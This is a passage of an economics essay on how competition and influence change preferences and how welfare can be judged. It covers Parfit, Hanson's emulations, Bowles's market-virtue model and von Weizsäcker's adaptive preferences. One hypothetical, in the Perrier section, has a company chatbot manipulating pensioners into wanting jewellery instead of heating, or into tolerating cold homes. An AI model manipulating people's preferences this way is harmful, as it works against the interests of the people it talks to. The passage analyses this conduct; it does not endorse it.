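Over three centuries, competition also affects who is born. Large policies change whom people meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which people live much worse for a long time. None of the people alive by then would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, although it clearly seems a bad choice. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

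Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. The principle implies that the policy in his example is worse, because it leaves later generations poor. But it doesn't imply that the valley is worse without its festivals, because the people who live there in year 300 are rich and like their lives. To call their world worse, someone would have to maintain that a life with festivals is better than an equally satisfied life without them, and no one's preferences in either world establish that.

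The ordinary Pareto test cannot compare the two worlds, because it compares welfare person by person and so needs the same people in both. In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2004) offer two ways to extend the test.

- An outcome is P-efficient if no feasible alternative would make any potential person better off without making another potential person worse off. The list includes everyone who might have been born, so the analyst has to decide how good or bad it is for someone not to be born.
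- An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone who lives in both outcomes better off without making anyone else who lives in both worse off. People who live in only one of the two do not count.

Suppose one person could have a whole loaf, or two people could have half a loaf each. Moving from two people to one is an improvement by the A-test, because the first person gains and the second does not count. The P-test also counts the second person, who would lose her life and her half-loaf, so if that life is better than never being born, both outcomes are efficient. Golosov and colleagues prove more generally that if everyone who is born is better off than if they had not been, and the unborn are indifferent to how others live, a change that removes anybody cannot be an improvement by the P-test. They take no position on what not being born is worth.

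Both tests apply to the erosion of values, though neither was designed for it. Suppose everyone now living in a valley wants its festivals to continue, and their successors could be either people who will hold festivals or different people who will not. Under the P-test, neither future is an improvement on the other, because each set of successors would lose by not being born. Under the A-test, only the present inhabitants count, because only they live in both futures. They all prefer the future with festivals, so the one without festivals is inefficient.

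The A-test can thus detect a loss through selection, but only when the people common to both outcomes agree. If one present inhabitant owns shares that would be worth more without the festivals, neither outcome counts as an improvement on the other. The test also gives the earlier generation complete authority over who comes after them. If all the present inhabitants disliked a minority and wanted successors who would keep it out, that would count as an improvement too, so the test cannot distinguish the craft from the barbers' ban. It also cannot compare two populations with no members in common.

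The A-test can also rank outcomes in a cycle. Suppose a parent can have any two of three possible children, Ann, Ben and Cara, and does not mind which. In the first possible family, Ann's well-being is 2 and Ben's is 1. In the second, Ben's is 2 and Cara's is 1. In the third, Cara's is 2 and Ann's is 1. Moving from the first family to the second helps Ben, the only child in both. Moving from the second to the third helps Cara, and moving from the third back to the first helps Ann. Every family is A-inefficient, because another improves on it. However, Golosov and colleagues proved in a 2007 technical supplement that at least one A-efficient outcome exists in all but exceptional cases.

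### Hanson's emulation economy

The economist Robin Hanson, from whom Alexander borrowed his self-editing minds, describes a case of replacement in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to scan particular human brains and run them as software. These emulations can do most jobs, and making another copy costs little more than the hardware to run it. Employers therefore copy the most productive workers until wages fall to roughly the cost of running one more copy. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people. Someone who insists on long holidays or refuses to be copied will have few or no copies. This can completely change the values of the working population even if no emulation edits itself or changes its mind.

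Dafoe describes the result as a world in which evolved machine agents have displaced biological humans economically and live in a Malthusian state, where their numbers grow until they earn only enough to survive. No superintelligence takes over at any particular moment. He adds that most value not adapted to market competition is lost.

Low wages are not a market failure in this economy, since they reflect what another worker costs. If the emulations are glad to exist, deleting any of them would make that emulation worse off, so their numbers do not fail the P-test. The A-test counts only the people who would be alive with or without emulations. Among them, those who own land or shares may become very rich, while those who live on wages lose their income. Since some gain and others lose, the A-test does not rank the two worlds, which leaves economists with a question of distribution between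 two groups of humans. This comparison leaves out the leisure and independence that employers bred out of the workforce. Hanson is less gloomy than Dafoe, partly because there would be so many emulations and they might well find their lives worth living.

### Values that help people earn

Selection does not always favour selfish people. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study which preferences survive. In their approach, people act on what they want, but the preferences of those who earn more become more common in the next generation. A person who wants something besides money may earn more than a selfish person because of how others respond to her.

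Two traders can each deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, they earn 3 each, and if both cheat, they earn 1 each. If only one cheats, he earns 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose some traders like to return whatever treatment they expect, so they deal honestly with one another and cheat those who cheat. If everyone can tell the two types apart, these reciprocators earn 3 from one another and 1 from cheats. Cheats earn 1 from everybody, so their share of traders shrinks.

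If nobody can tell the types apart, a cheat earns 1 more than an honest trader would against the same partner, and honesty disappears. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this contrast in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When people can observe each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient in terms of earnings. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in earnings, meaning that nobody could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. In this game, the only such equilibrium is mutual cheating.

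Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that moral preferences can survive even if nobody can see them, provided that people meet their own kind more often than by chance, as in families and villages. Suppose a fraction *s* of each type's dealings is always with its own type and the rest are random. Honest traders gain 3*s* from the guaranteed dealings with their own kind, while cheating brings an advantage of 1, so honesty wins if *s* is more than one-third. Alger and Weibull call the surviving type *homo moralis*, a person who gives some weight to her own earnings and some to what she would earn if everybody acted as she does. Selection favours a weight of *s* on the latter, and in this game she is honest when that weight exceeds one-third.

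These models are a serious objection to the view that only selfish people can survive competition. They also fit the field evidence on fairness. Henrich and his co-authors thought fairness might have spread because fair groups prospered. But the process these models describe protects only values that raise earnings for the people who share them. The fish farmers' use of filters meets this condition, since every farm earns more when all the farms use filters.

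The workshops' craft has no such protection. Recognising a fellow craft-lover does not help an owner earn more, because two craft-lovers together earn less than two owners who do not care about craft. *Homo moralis* would also drop the craft, since doing so raises her income both as things stand and if everyone did the same. The result is the same if children copy successful neighbours instead of inheriting their parents' tastes, as Bowles's model of cultural transmission allows. In all of these models, a value that lowers everyone's income is unprotected as long as income decides whose values spread.

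### Earning first and spending later

Someone who would fall behind by acting on her values might still survive by behaving exactly like her competitors until she no longer has to compete. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that people who want to spread happiness through the universe could expand almost as fast as people who only want to expand, by putting nearly everything into growth at first and using the resources for happiness later. In 2019 Christiano named the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian and an imaginary agent that wants only paperclips, who gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them afterwards.

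Blume and Easley's theorem supports this argument up to a point. In the economy they study, what people enjoy does not affect their survival, as long as they are patient and judge the future accurately. If the feasting town had a discount factor of 0.98 like its neighbour, it would keep 90 per cent of consumption for ever. It could still hold its festivals, since it could spend 2 per cent of its wealth each year on whatever it liked, as the thrifty town does.

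But people who want to keep their share must be as patient as their most patient rival. If a town spends 2 per cent of its wealth a year and a newcomer reinvests everything, the town's wealth relative to the newcomer's halves about every 34 years. Carlsmith calls an extreme version of this rival a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. In his example, locusts that reach a new galaxy might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Copying that strategy would be pointless for anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for paperclips.

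Some values also cannot be put off until later. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* distinguishes two things that people call values. One is a goal that need not be connected to how its holder survives, such as making paperclips. The other is a way of living by which people survive and carry on, as in traditional cultures. A workshop owner can earn money by any method and spend it on paperclips later, but she cannot put off her craft in the same way, because it is how she earns the money. Carlsmith gives similar examples. People who refuse to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy of lying, and people who want to protect frail human beings have a weakness that their rivals do not share.

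People who wait to act on a value may lose it in the meantime. A town that gave up its festivals for a century in order to grow would escape selection, but its residents might come to care less about festivals, as the workshop owners did about their craft. They would then no longer want to spend the money from that growth on festivals, as earlier generations had planned. The argument from patience therefore works only if people can preserve a value while nobody acts on it, which also takes resources. Carlsmith remarks that competitors who do not care what their successors value do not need to spend those resources.

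He admits that his own argument is "a little cheat-sy", since he can choose any rival from all imaginable value systems. Some imaginary rival will nearly always have an advantage, but real competition may never produce it. One respondent to the talk questions how much such a rival could take, and thinks it about 80 per cent likely that whoever reaches resources in space first could defend them with few resources, since attackers would have to come a long way. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. The figure is a guess. The same question arises on Earth, where secure property slows the loss of existing wealth. A community that owns its meadows outright can go on using them, however much richer the neighbours become.

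Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of competition from races that leave every participant worse off, and thinks Alexander's essay conflates them. Agreements can end a wasteful race because all the participants want it to end. Locusts would not sign such an agreement, because they already have what they want. Protecting a value from locusts would mean stopping people from creating them or limiting their growth, and Carlsmith finds both frightening because of the control they require.

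Under the A-test, the timing of a ban seems to matter. Before any such agents exist, a ban on creating them harms nobody who lives in both outcomes, except the people who hoped to profit from making them. Once they exist, limiting their growth makes them worse off, and the economist again faces a conflict between the preferences of two groups. Under the P-test, if existing would be good for the agents, even an early ban harms those it prevents, because they already count as potential people.

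## Treating the formation of preferences as an externality

An economist could accept that competition changes what people want and still see no need for a new kind of analysis. If a firm's conduct weakens its neighbours' attachment to a craft, that is an externality, like factory smoke that dirties nearby laundry, and a tax or an agreement could address either one.

It is hard to decide how large the tax should be. Pigou's rule sets it equal to the damage, which economists usually measure by what the victims would pay to avoid it. A laundry owner wants clean sheets both before and after the factory opens, so it hardly matters when the economist asks her. But the workshop owners' answers change over time. In year 0, each would pay up to 2 a year for an agreement to keep the craft. In year 8, each would accept the same agreement only in return for at least 0.5 a year. To measure the damage,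 the economist needs a standard that stays fixed while preferences change. Candidates include a deeper layer of tastes, each person's ranking of whole lives, and income.

### Fixed tastes and changing capital

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) explains how people's tastes could appear to change when they have not. In its theory, a household wants things such as the enjoyment of music, and produces them from market goods, its own time and its skills. How much a person enjoys an hour of music depends on her "consumption capital", the knowledge and experience she has built up by listening. The more she has heard, the less time each unit of enjoyment takes, so she consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall had described such a person as acquiring a stronger taste for music.

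Stigler and Becker call an addiction harmful if consuming something now leaves less capital for enjoying it later. A heroin user gets less euphoria from each dose over time. If she is very reluctant to go without euphoria, she takes larger doses and still gets less of it than before. They conclude that a user who correctly foresaw all this and took heroin anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped her.

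They answer Galbraith in the same way. If an advertisement convinces people that a tonic gives twice as much energy as they had thought, the perceived price of energy halves. People may then buy more tonic without wanting energy any more than before. This explanation works whether or not the advertisement is true, so an economist evaluating the advertising still has to decide whether an imagined benefit counts.

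On this account, the workshop owners' tastes have not changed. *w* has fallen because, after eight years without practice, they have less capital for enjoying the craft. Since their tastes are the same, a unit of well-being means the same in every year, and an economist can say that each owner loses 2 a year (7 minus 5) in year 8, just as in year 0.

The advice for year 8 may change as well. Suppose that practising the craft again would raise *w* by 0.5 a year. Each owner would lose 0.5 in the first year, break even in the second, gain 0.5 in the third and eventually gain 2 a year. If the owners care enough about their future, R/R is inefficient even in year 8, because going back to the craft is an investment that would benefit them both.

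Stigler and Becker's claim about heroin is also true of an owner considered on her own. If her rival has dropped the craft, she is better off dropping it too, even if she foresees exactly how her enjoyment will fade. A ban on dropping it would harm her if it applied only to her, but would benefit both owners if it applied to both. People with foresight take into account the future harm to themselves, but here part of the harm falls on the rival.

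They describe a similar case in their discussion of fashion, although they draw no conclusion about welfare from it. A person's distinction depends partly on her own efforts and partly on her social environment, which deteriorates when other people make more effort. If everyone buys a new coat to keep up, they may all end up no more distinguished than before and with less money. Nobody's tastes have changed, and an economist can count the waste as an ordinary externality.

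But the loss of 2 a year in the workshops depends entirely on the assumption that tastes are fixed. An owner whose capital has shrunk may behave just like one whose taste has changed, so we may not be able to tell from her choices alone which has happened. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly. They defend it by its success in explaining behaviour, which is a reason to use it for prediction.

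The example of the barbers shows what can go wrong when economists use this approach for evaluation. An economist could say that the barbers still have their old taste for an exclusive shop and have only run down their capital for enjoying one. She would then have to conclude that each barber loses 2 a year by getting used to his new customers, and perhaps that with practice he could learn to enjoy turning them away again.

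### Choosing what to want

Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, let preferences change but assume that people see the changes coming. In their model, everything a person does satisfies her present wants to some degree and also shapes the personality, skills, knowledge and values on which her later wants depend. Dull piano lessons, for example, can make forty years of concerts more enjoyable. Albert and Hahnel compare this to the theory of human capital. Economists who treated education purely as consumption misjudged its value because they left out its effect on later earnings. They make a similar mistake when they leave out its effect on later enjoyment.

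Albert and Hahnel prove that the first welfare theorem still holds in a model where everyone knows how today's work and consumption will change them, and chooses the life with the greatest total satisfaction they can afford. The proof is the usual one, except that people rank whole lives instead of bundles of goods. Albert and Hahnel suggest that the result is unsurprising, since a market that gives people the goods they want could also give them the wants they would like to have. But the ranking has to compare lives in which a person wants different things, so it already includes a judgement about which wants are worth having.

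People in this model also adjust their wants to prices. Somebody who expects fish to become expensive has a reason to learn to like beans. The adjustment can be efficient if fish do cost more to supply. But Albert and Hahnel argue that if a price is higher than the true cost, the same adjustment makes the error grow from year to year and hides it.

Suppose a concert costs 10 to provide for each listener, but a monopolist charges 16. At first a typical resident attends 14 concerts a year, instead of the 20 she would attend at a price of 10. Because concerts are expensive, fewer residents take music lessons, and after some years the typical resident attends only 6. If the price then fell to 10, she would attend 12. An economist who took present preferences as given would therefore find that the high price kept her from 6 concerts a year, although she would be attending 14 more if the price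 had always been 10.

In the workshops, too, dropping the craft is underpriced because an owner doesn't have to compensate her rival for the harm, and the loss an economist measures by the owners' current preferences falls to zero by year 5. Albert and Hahnel's argument gives a reason to distrust the later measurements, but it doesn't fully apply because it concerns people who choose their future wants with complete knowledge, whereas the owners never chose to care less about their craft.

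Real people seldom choose their wants in this way. In his 1998 article, Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people usually do without intending to. An owner who fails to foresee how she will change harms herself by mistake, and better information might have helped her. Information would not be enough if her conduct also changed what other people want, because she would have no reason to consider the effect on them. Albert and Hahnel's proof assumes that there are no externalities, so one person's choices do not change anyone else's preferences. Someone who thinks that competition erodes values will reject that assumption.

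### Bowles's cultural market failure

Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, drops it and shows that a market failure can follow even if markets work perfectly in every other respect. His model has two variables. The extent of the market, *m*, is how much of their livelihood people get through markets, as opposed to families, communities, firms or the state. Civic virtue, *v*, could be the proportion of people who are honest, hard-working and generous even to strangers. Each affects the other:

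- Markets reduce virtue. For any given *m*, virtue settles at a level *v*(*m*), which is lower where markets are more extensive. Bowles bases this assumption on experiments in which incentives crowd out moral motives.
- Virtue reduces the use of markets. Where people trust one another, a partnership or an exchange of favours may do the job cheaply. Where they do not, buying from a stranger at a fixed price is safer. For any given *v*, the use of markets therefore settles at a level *m*(*v*), which is lower where people are more virtuous.

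Society is in equilibrium where both relations hold. Bowles makes the strongest assumption he can in favour of free choice. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he supposes that people choose between markets and other arrangements to minimise the costs of doing business. The resulting *m* maximises society's income *y* at the existing level of virtue, so *y*ₘ = 0, where *y*ₘ is the extra income from slightly more use of markets with virtue held constant.

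A planner who knows that markets affect virtue would not hold it constant. For her, the full effect of a little more *m* on income is

*y*ₘ + *y*ᵥ × *v*′(*m*),

where *y*ᵥ is the extra income from slightly more virtue, and *v*′(*m*) is the change in virtue when markets expand slightly. Where people have settled by their own choices, the first term is zero. The second is negative, since virtue raises income and markets reduce virtue. Restricting markets slightly would therefore raise income. The planner should continue until the two terms cancel out, which gives Bowles's condition:

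*v*′(*m*) = −*y*ₘ / *y*ᵥ.

At that point, the income gained directly from a little more use of markets equals the income lost through the virtue it destroys.

Nobody acting in their own interest reaches this point, for the same reason that the fish farmers disconnect their filters. A firm that replaces a handshake with a detailed contract saves itself some trouble but makes people in general very slightly less trustworthy, and almost all of that harm falls on others.

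Bowles presents the remedy as a conversation between an economist and an imaginary legislator. The legislator rejects a programme of moral education because she thinks a liberal state should not favour any particular idea of the good life. Instead she makes market transactions more expensive, for example with a tax like the Tobin tax. She does not need an opinion about which values are better, because she judges the tax by its effect on income, even though it works only by changing what people care about.

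### An example with numbers

Suppose that income and virtue are

*y* = *av* + *m* − *m*²/2 − *mv*/2 and *v* = 0.8 − 0.5*m*.

The term *av* is virtue's direct contribution to income, which rises with *a*. Markets also add to income, but by less and less as they spread. The last term makes the gain from markets smaller when people are virtuous, because the alternatives to markets then work better.

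People who take virtue as given increase their use of markets until *y*ₘ = 1 − *m* − *v*/2 is zero, so *m* = 1 − *v*/2. Combining this with the equation for virtue gives *m* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.4. This result doesn't depend on *a*, because nobody considers virtue's contribution to income when choosing a contract. The planner substitutes the equation for virtue into the equation for income, which gives *y* = 0.8*a* + (0.6 − 0.5*a*)*m* − 0.25*m*². Income is then highest at *m* = 1.2 − *a*.

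| Value of *a* | *m* and *v* by private choice | Income | *m* and *v* by the planner's choice | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.41 |

When *a* is 1, people left to choose privately use markets four times as much as the planner would like, and income is 0.09 lower than it could be. At the planner's outcome, *y*ₘ is 0.45 and *y*ᵥ is 0.9, so −*y*ₘ/*y*ᵥ is −0.5, which equals *v*′(*m*) as Bowles's condition requires. A tax of 0.45 per unit of market use would bring people to this outcome. The tax equals the damage each unit of market use does there, since each one destroys 0.5 units of virtue, and a unit of virtue is worth 0.9.

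When *a* is 0.4, the market failure disappears, although people are no more virtuous than before. At *m* = 0.8, extra virtue directly adds 0.4 to income per unit and takes away 0.4 per unit by making markets less useful, so its marginal product is zero. Restricting markets to 0.2 would still raise virtue to 0.7, but income would fall from 0.48 to 0.39.

If *a* is only 0.2, the planner would expand markets and reduce virtue further. This goes beyond Bowles's case, since he assumes that virtue raises income, but it follows from the same method. He acknowledges in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?* (2011) that the market failure "places no normative weight whatsoever on virtues per se". Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, similarly models virtue as human capital, and so as a means to other ends instead of a taste.

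An economist can therefore use Bowles's method without imposing her own moral views, but the method cannot detect the loss of a value that costs its holder money. A planner who maximised income would want both workshop owners to drop the craft, even in year 0, when both would rather keep it. The method protects much the same values that tend to survive selection, because both protection and survival depend on how a value affects income.

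The two relations in the model also reinforce each other. Suppose the decline of traditional institutions, such as churches and extended families, reduces virtue by 0.1 at every level of *m*. People respond by relying more on markets, which reduces virtue further, for a total fall of 0.13 in the example. Bowles shows that if the relations are curved, a society may have two stable outcomes, one with much more virtue than the other. A small further decline in tradition can remove the better outcome and send the society to the worse one.

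The case for restricting markets depends on *v*′(*m*) being negative. If trade makes people more trustworthy, as Montesquieu thought, traders benefit others without being paid for it, and the same planner should subsidise markets. Bowles doubts the broader thesis that market societies live off virtues inherited from tradition. In one set of experiments, students could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish one another, and those in Boston and Copenhagen contributed far more than those in Riyadh or Athens.

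He suspects that other liberal institutions make up for any damage that markets do. The rule of law, for example, makes it less risky to trust strangers. In his example, two traders get 4 each if both are honest and 2 each if both cheat. Without effective courts, an honest trader who meets a cheat gets nothing and the cheat gets 3, so a trader does better by being honest only if more than two-thirds of strangers are honest. If courts raise the victim's payoff to 1 and cut the cheat's to 2, that threshold falls to one-third. A government might therefore increase virtue without taxing markets, although better courts would also encourage people to use markets more.

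### When higher income is a Pareto improvement

In a caption, Bowles calls the planner's outcome "Pareto-superior", but he shows only that total income is higher. Some people could still lose. In the example with *a* = 1, people who make a living arranging market transactions would probably lose from a tax that cut the use of markets by three-quarters. For this to be a Pareto improvement, the government would have to share out the gain of 0.09 so that nobody ended up worse off.

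The gain also takes time. When the tax begins, virtue is still 0.4. People immediately reduce their use of markets to 0.35, and income falls from 0.72 to 0.62 even if the government returns all the revenue. Income then rises as virtue recovers, but it passes its old level only when virtue reaches about 0.56. The people who lose income at first will share in the gain if this takes a few years, but many of them will die first if it takes generations. The government would then have to compensate them before the gain arrives, perhaps by borrowing against later income.

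People care about things other than income. A mother may prefer paying for childcare to owing her relatives a favour. If the tax makes her rely on them, she could be worse off even with more money.

Becoming more virtuous can leave a person better off by his new preferences but worse off by his old ones. Suppose a selfish man's income rises from 72 to 81 as the people around him become more trustworthy, and he becomes generous too. He now gives away 15 and keeps 66. By his new preferences he is better off, because he has more to keep or give. By his old preferences he is worse off, because he used to have 72 to spend on himself. If he gave away less than 9, he would be better off by both sets of preferences. An economist could then call the change an improvement for him without choosing between the two sets, and without assuming, as Stigler and Becker do, that his tastes never changed.

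Bowles's *v* measures how common virtue is, so it rises whether dishonest people become honest or honest people replace them. If they are replaced, the ordinary Pareto test can't be applied, because it requires the same people in both outcomes, though total income can still be compared.

Economists can apply the same approach to other traits. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models people's attitudes to risk as depending on their exposure to market risks. A planner who used income to evaluate a change in these attitudes would again have to ask whether people gained, judged by both their earlier and their current attitudes.

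### Manipulation and impersonal competition

Perrier studies a more direct influence on preferences. He starts from the second welfare theorem. According to this theorem, which requires stronger conditions than the first, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. He asks when this would remain true in an economy with AI systems that can model and alter people's preferences.

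Suppose a government wants pensioners to have warm homes, and calculates that they would buy enough heating if each received a grant of £500. After the grants arrive, but before anyone buys fuel, a company's chatbot persuades the pensioners that they would rather have jewellery. The market then supplies what they ask for, and their homes stay cold.

Perrier calls this kind of effect a manipulation externality. He models preference formation as a rule that maps a person's history, including what she has learned and lived through, to what she wants. A manipulation externality occurs when another agent's action changes this rule and so changes which affordable options she prefers to the outcome the government intended. The change counts only if nobody has anticipated it, priced it, compensated her for it or regulated it by assigning rights. Perrier treats changes that come from public information,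 or from the person's own "admissible" learning, as benign.

He limits the term to shifts "strategically induced by another agent's action", which seems to leave out impersonal competition, since neither workshop owner dropped the craft to change what the other wanted. The formal definition also appears to leave them out, because a rival's decision to drop the craft changes an owner's history but not the rule by which her attachment fades. This distinction between history and rule is hard to maintain, because the pensioners' conversation with the chatbot is also part of their history. The clearest difference between the cases is that somebody intended the chatbot's effect.

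An externality does not usually have to be intended. Pigou's factory owner does not mean to dirty anyone's laundry, and the fish farmers do not pollute the lake to hurt one another. Impersonal competition can therefore impose an externality on people's preferences without anyone trying to manipulate them. Such unintended influence could be a larger problem than manipulation, since Bowles found in 1998 that it seemed to affect preferences at least as powerfully as advertising or indoctrination in the cases researchers had studied. It is also harder to regulate. A government can forbid a company to deploy a particular chatbot, but when thousands of firms each weaken a value slightly, it has to tax or restrict ordinary business.

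Perrier's definition also leaves out some deliberate changes to preferences. It treats a change as benign if, afterwards, the person can afford nothing she would prefer to the intended outcome. This suits his purpose of finding out whether a market can deliver an outcome that a government has chosen, because a change that reconciles people to that outcome does not make it harder to deliver. But suppose the government had chosen an efficient outcome in which the pensioners' homes stayed cold. If a chatbot persuaded the pensioners to stop minding the cold, that change would count as benign.

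## Welfare criteria that allow preferences to change

If a chatbot persuades pensioners to be content with cold homes, an economist who calls this a loss has to decide whether to judge by the pensioners' preferences before the conversation or after it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several criteria that do more than pick one of the two. These criteria can be tested on the workshops, where the owners' attachment to the craft, *w*, falls from 3 to 0.5 over eight years without it. The owners prefer K/K to R/R by 7 to 5 at the start, and R/R to K/K by 5 to 4.5 at the end.

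### Agreement between earlier and later preferences

Under the most cautious criterion, an outcome is better only if people prefer it both before and after their preferences change. The owners' earlier and later preferences rank K/K and R/R differently, so neither outcome is better than the other.

The criterion settles some cases. An economist could recommend bringing the craft back if it cost each owner less than 0.5 in income, because owners value it at that much even under their later preferences. She could recommend giving it up if that raised each owner's income by more than 3. In the workshops the difference in income is 1, which lies between these limits, so the criterion does not settle that case.

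Carroll and his co-authors proposed a similar rule for AI systems, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences involved. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. But doing nothing is not neutral in the workshops, since it lets the craft disappear if chosen in year 0 and leaves things as they are if chosen in year 8.

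### Improvement in small steps

Von Weizsäcker judges each change in a series by the preferences people have when they make it. He assumes that someone who keeps living the same way eventually settles into preferences suited to that life. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she still prefers *y* once she is used to *y*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. People with fixed preferences meet this condition, and so does someone who always prefers the city she lives in.

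The definition excludes a person who moves to Paris because she prefers it and, once settled, wishes she were back in Berlin. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences like hers anti-adaptive and associates them with a liking for change for its own sake.

A change from *x* to *y* is an improvement step if a person who is used to *x* prefers *y*. An improvement sequence is a series of such steps in which she gets used to each new situation before taking the next step. The sequence is circular if it returns to its starting point. If circular sequences were possible, a person might welcome every change and still gain nothing.

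Adaptive preferences don't rule this out by themselves. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options:

- Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C.
- Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A.
- Someone used to C ranks them A, C, B.

A person moves from A to B to C and back to A without regretting any move. The first two theorems therefore need further conditions.

**Theorem 1.** If preferences are adaptive, continuous and regular, and people always want more, then no improvement sequence is circular. Continuity means that a small enough change in goods or tastes does not reverse a strict preference. An indifference curve connects baskets that a person likes equally. With two goods, regularity means that the indifference curves for two different tastes through the same basket either coincide or meet only there. With more goods, the theorem also requires that if improvement steps lead from *x*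 to *z* through some third basket, they can also lead there through a mixture of *x* and *z*.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose that a person's preferences are continuous, she always wants more, no improvement sequence is circular, and what she eventually buys on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes. Then there is a "quasi-utility function" *V*, which assigns each basket a number that does not change with her tastes. *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. These assumptions also imply that her preferences are adaptive.

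He proves both theorems for people who adapt fully between one choice and the next. When people adapt gradually, he needs a stronger assumption, which he calls smooth adaptation, to prove Theorem 1.

For an invented example of such a function, suppose a woman eats *p* kilos of potatoes and *b* kilos of bread a month, and her dissatisfaction is *r*/*p* + 1/*b*, where *r* is the ratio of potatoes to bread that she is used to. At first she eats 2 kilos of potatoes and 8 of bread.

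| Potatoes and bread now | Potatoes and bread offered | Dissatisfaction now | Dissatisfaction with the offer | Does she accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 9 and 4 | 0.250 | 0.278 | No |
| 2 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 0.250 | 0.229 | Yes |
| 4 and 6 | 9 and 4 | 0.333 | 0.324 | Yes |

She refuses to go straight from the first diet to the last, but accepts both steps of the gradual route. Here *V* is *p* × *b*, which rises from 16 to 24 to 36. If she is used to *p*₀ and *b*₀, her dissatisfaction is 2/*b*₀, so she accepts a new diet only if *r*/*p* + 1/*b* is less than 2/*b*₀. The sum of two positive numbers is never less than twice the square root of their product, so *p* × *b* must be greater than *p*₀ × *b*₀. Every step she accepts therefore raises *V*, and she can never return to an earlier diet.

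To judge welfare from these sequences, von Weizsäcker adds an Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people offered a choice between an improvement sequence and staying at its starting point will choose the sequence, even though they know their preferences will change, provided they expect the sequence not to be circular. This is the only place where he compares one set of preferences with another, and he regards the assumption as weak.

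Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, writes that the axiom seems plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. He also notes that people can prefer a whole sequence without thinking its end is better than its beginning. To conclude that the end is better, an economist needs a further principle, which von Weizsäcker never states.

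### Can small steps lead back to the craft?

Neither move between K/K and R/R is an improvement step, because the owners prefer whichever of the two they are used to.

Competition did not lead the owners through a series of improvements either. Suppose one owner dropped the craft shortly before the other, while *w* was still 3. Her well-being rose from 7 to 8, then fell to 5 when the other followed. The other's well-being fell from 7 to 4, then rose to 5. Even in year 8, an economist can therefore object that competition imposed the change against the preferences the owners had when it happened, but cannot yet recommend going back.

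Allowing the craft to be used for part of the work may change this. Suppose both owners could use the craft for the same share *h* of their work, earning 5 − *h* and gaining *w* × *h* from the craft. Suppose also that *w* settles at 0.5 + 2.5*h*, so that it is 0.5 if they never use the craft and 3 if they use it for all their work. Owners who use the craft for less than a fifth of their work then have a *w* below 1 and want to use it less, while those above a fifth want to use it more. If they can choose a common share, they will stay at either extreme once they have reached it.

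A small temporary subsidy would be enough to move the owners from R/R back to K/K. If they raised the craft's share by a tenth at a time and got used to each new level, they would welcome every step as long as each owner received a subsidy of just over 0.075 until the share reached a half. They would need no subsidy after that. A single jump to K/K would need a subsidy of more than 0.5.

In this example *V* is income plus 0.5*h* + 1.25*h*², so it is 5.75 for K/K and 5 for R/R. The craft contributes 1.75, the average of *w* over all shares from zero to full use, while giving it up raises income by only 1. No improvement sequence leads from K/K to R/R. But this result depends on how quickly the attachment fades. If *w* were close to 0.5 at every share below nine-tenths, its average would be less than 1, and *V* would be higher for R/R.

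The owners' eventual choice here depends on where they start, which violates a condition of Theorem 2, but von Weizsäcker says he can derive a similar result for two goods. He suspects that such local optima are common. For example, the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care. He thinks two of the three countries could probably improve by adopting another's system, but that voters would not allow it.

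The criterion can thus detect conversion in cases where the two profiles, used separately, give contradictory results. But the barbers' numbers are the same as the workshops', so the same small subsidies would lead the barbers back to their ban, and this would count as progress under *V*.

Vanberg also warns that if *V* shows what is truly better for people, an economist may decide that they are wrong about their own interests and force them to move straight to it, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. The owners would refuse a direct return to K/K in year 8, and the Improvement Axiom supports only a gradual one.

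### Projects that people approve of afterwards

Von Weizsäcker's third theorem extends the theory to public and private projects. In a society with suitable individual rights, and if what he calls social preferences adapt too, people who approve of a project beforehand will still approve of it once it has changed their preferences. This makes it reasonable to act on present preferences. But people may also reject a project that they would later have been glad of. For example, the Prussian kings had great trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, but once people were used to them, they preferred them to other staples.

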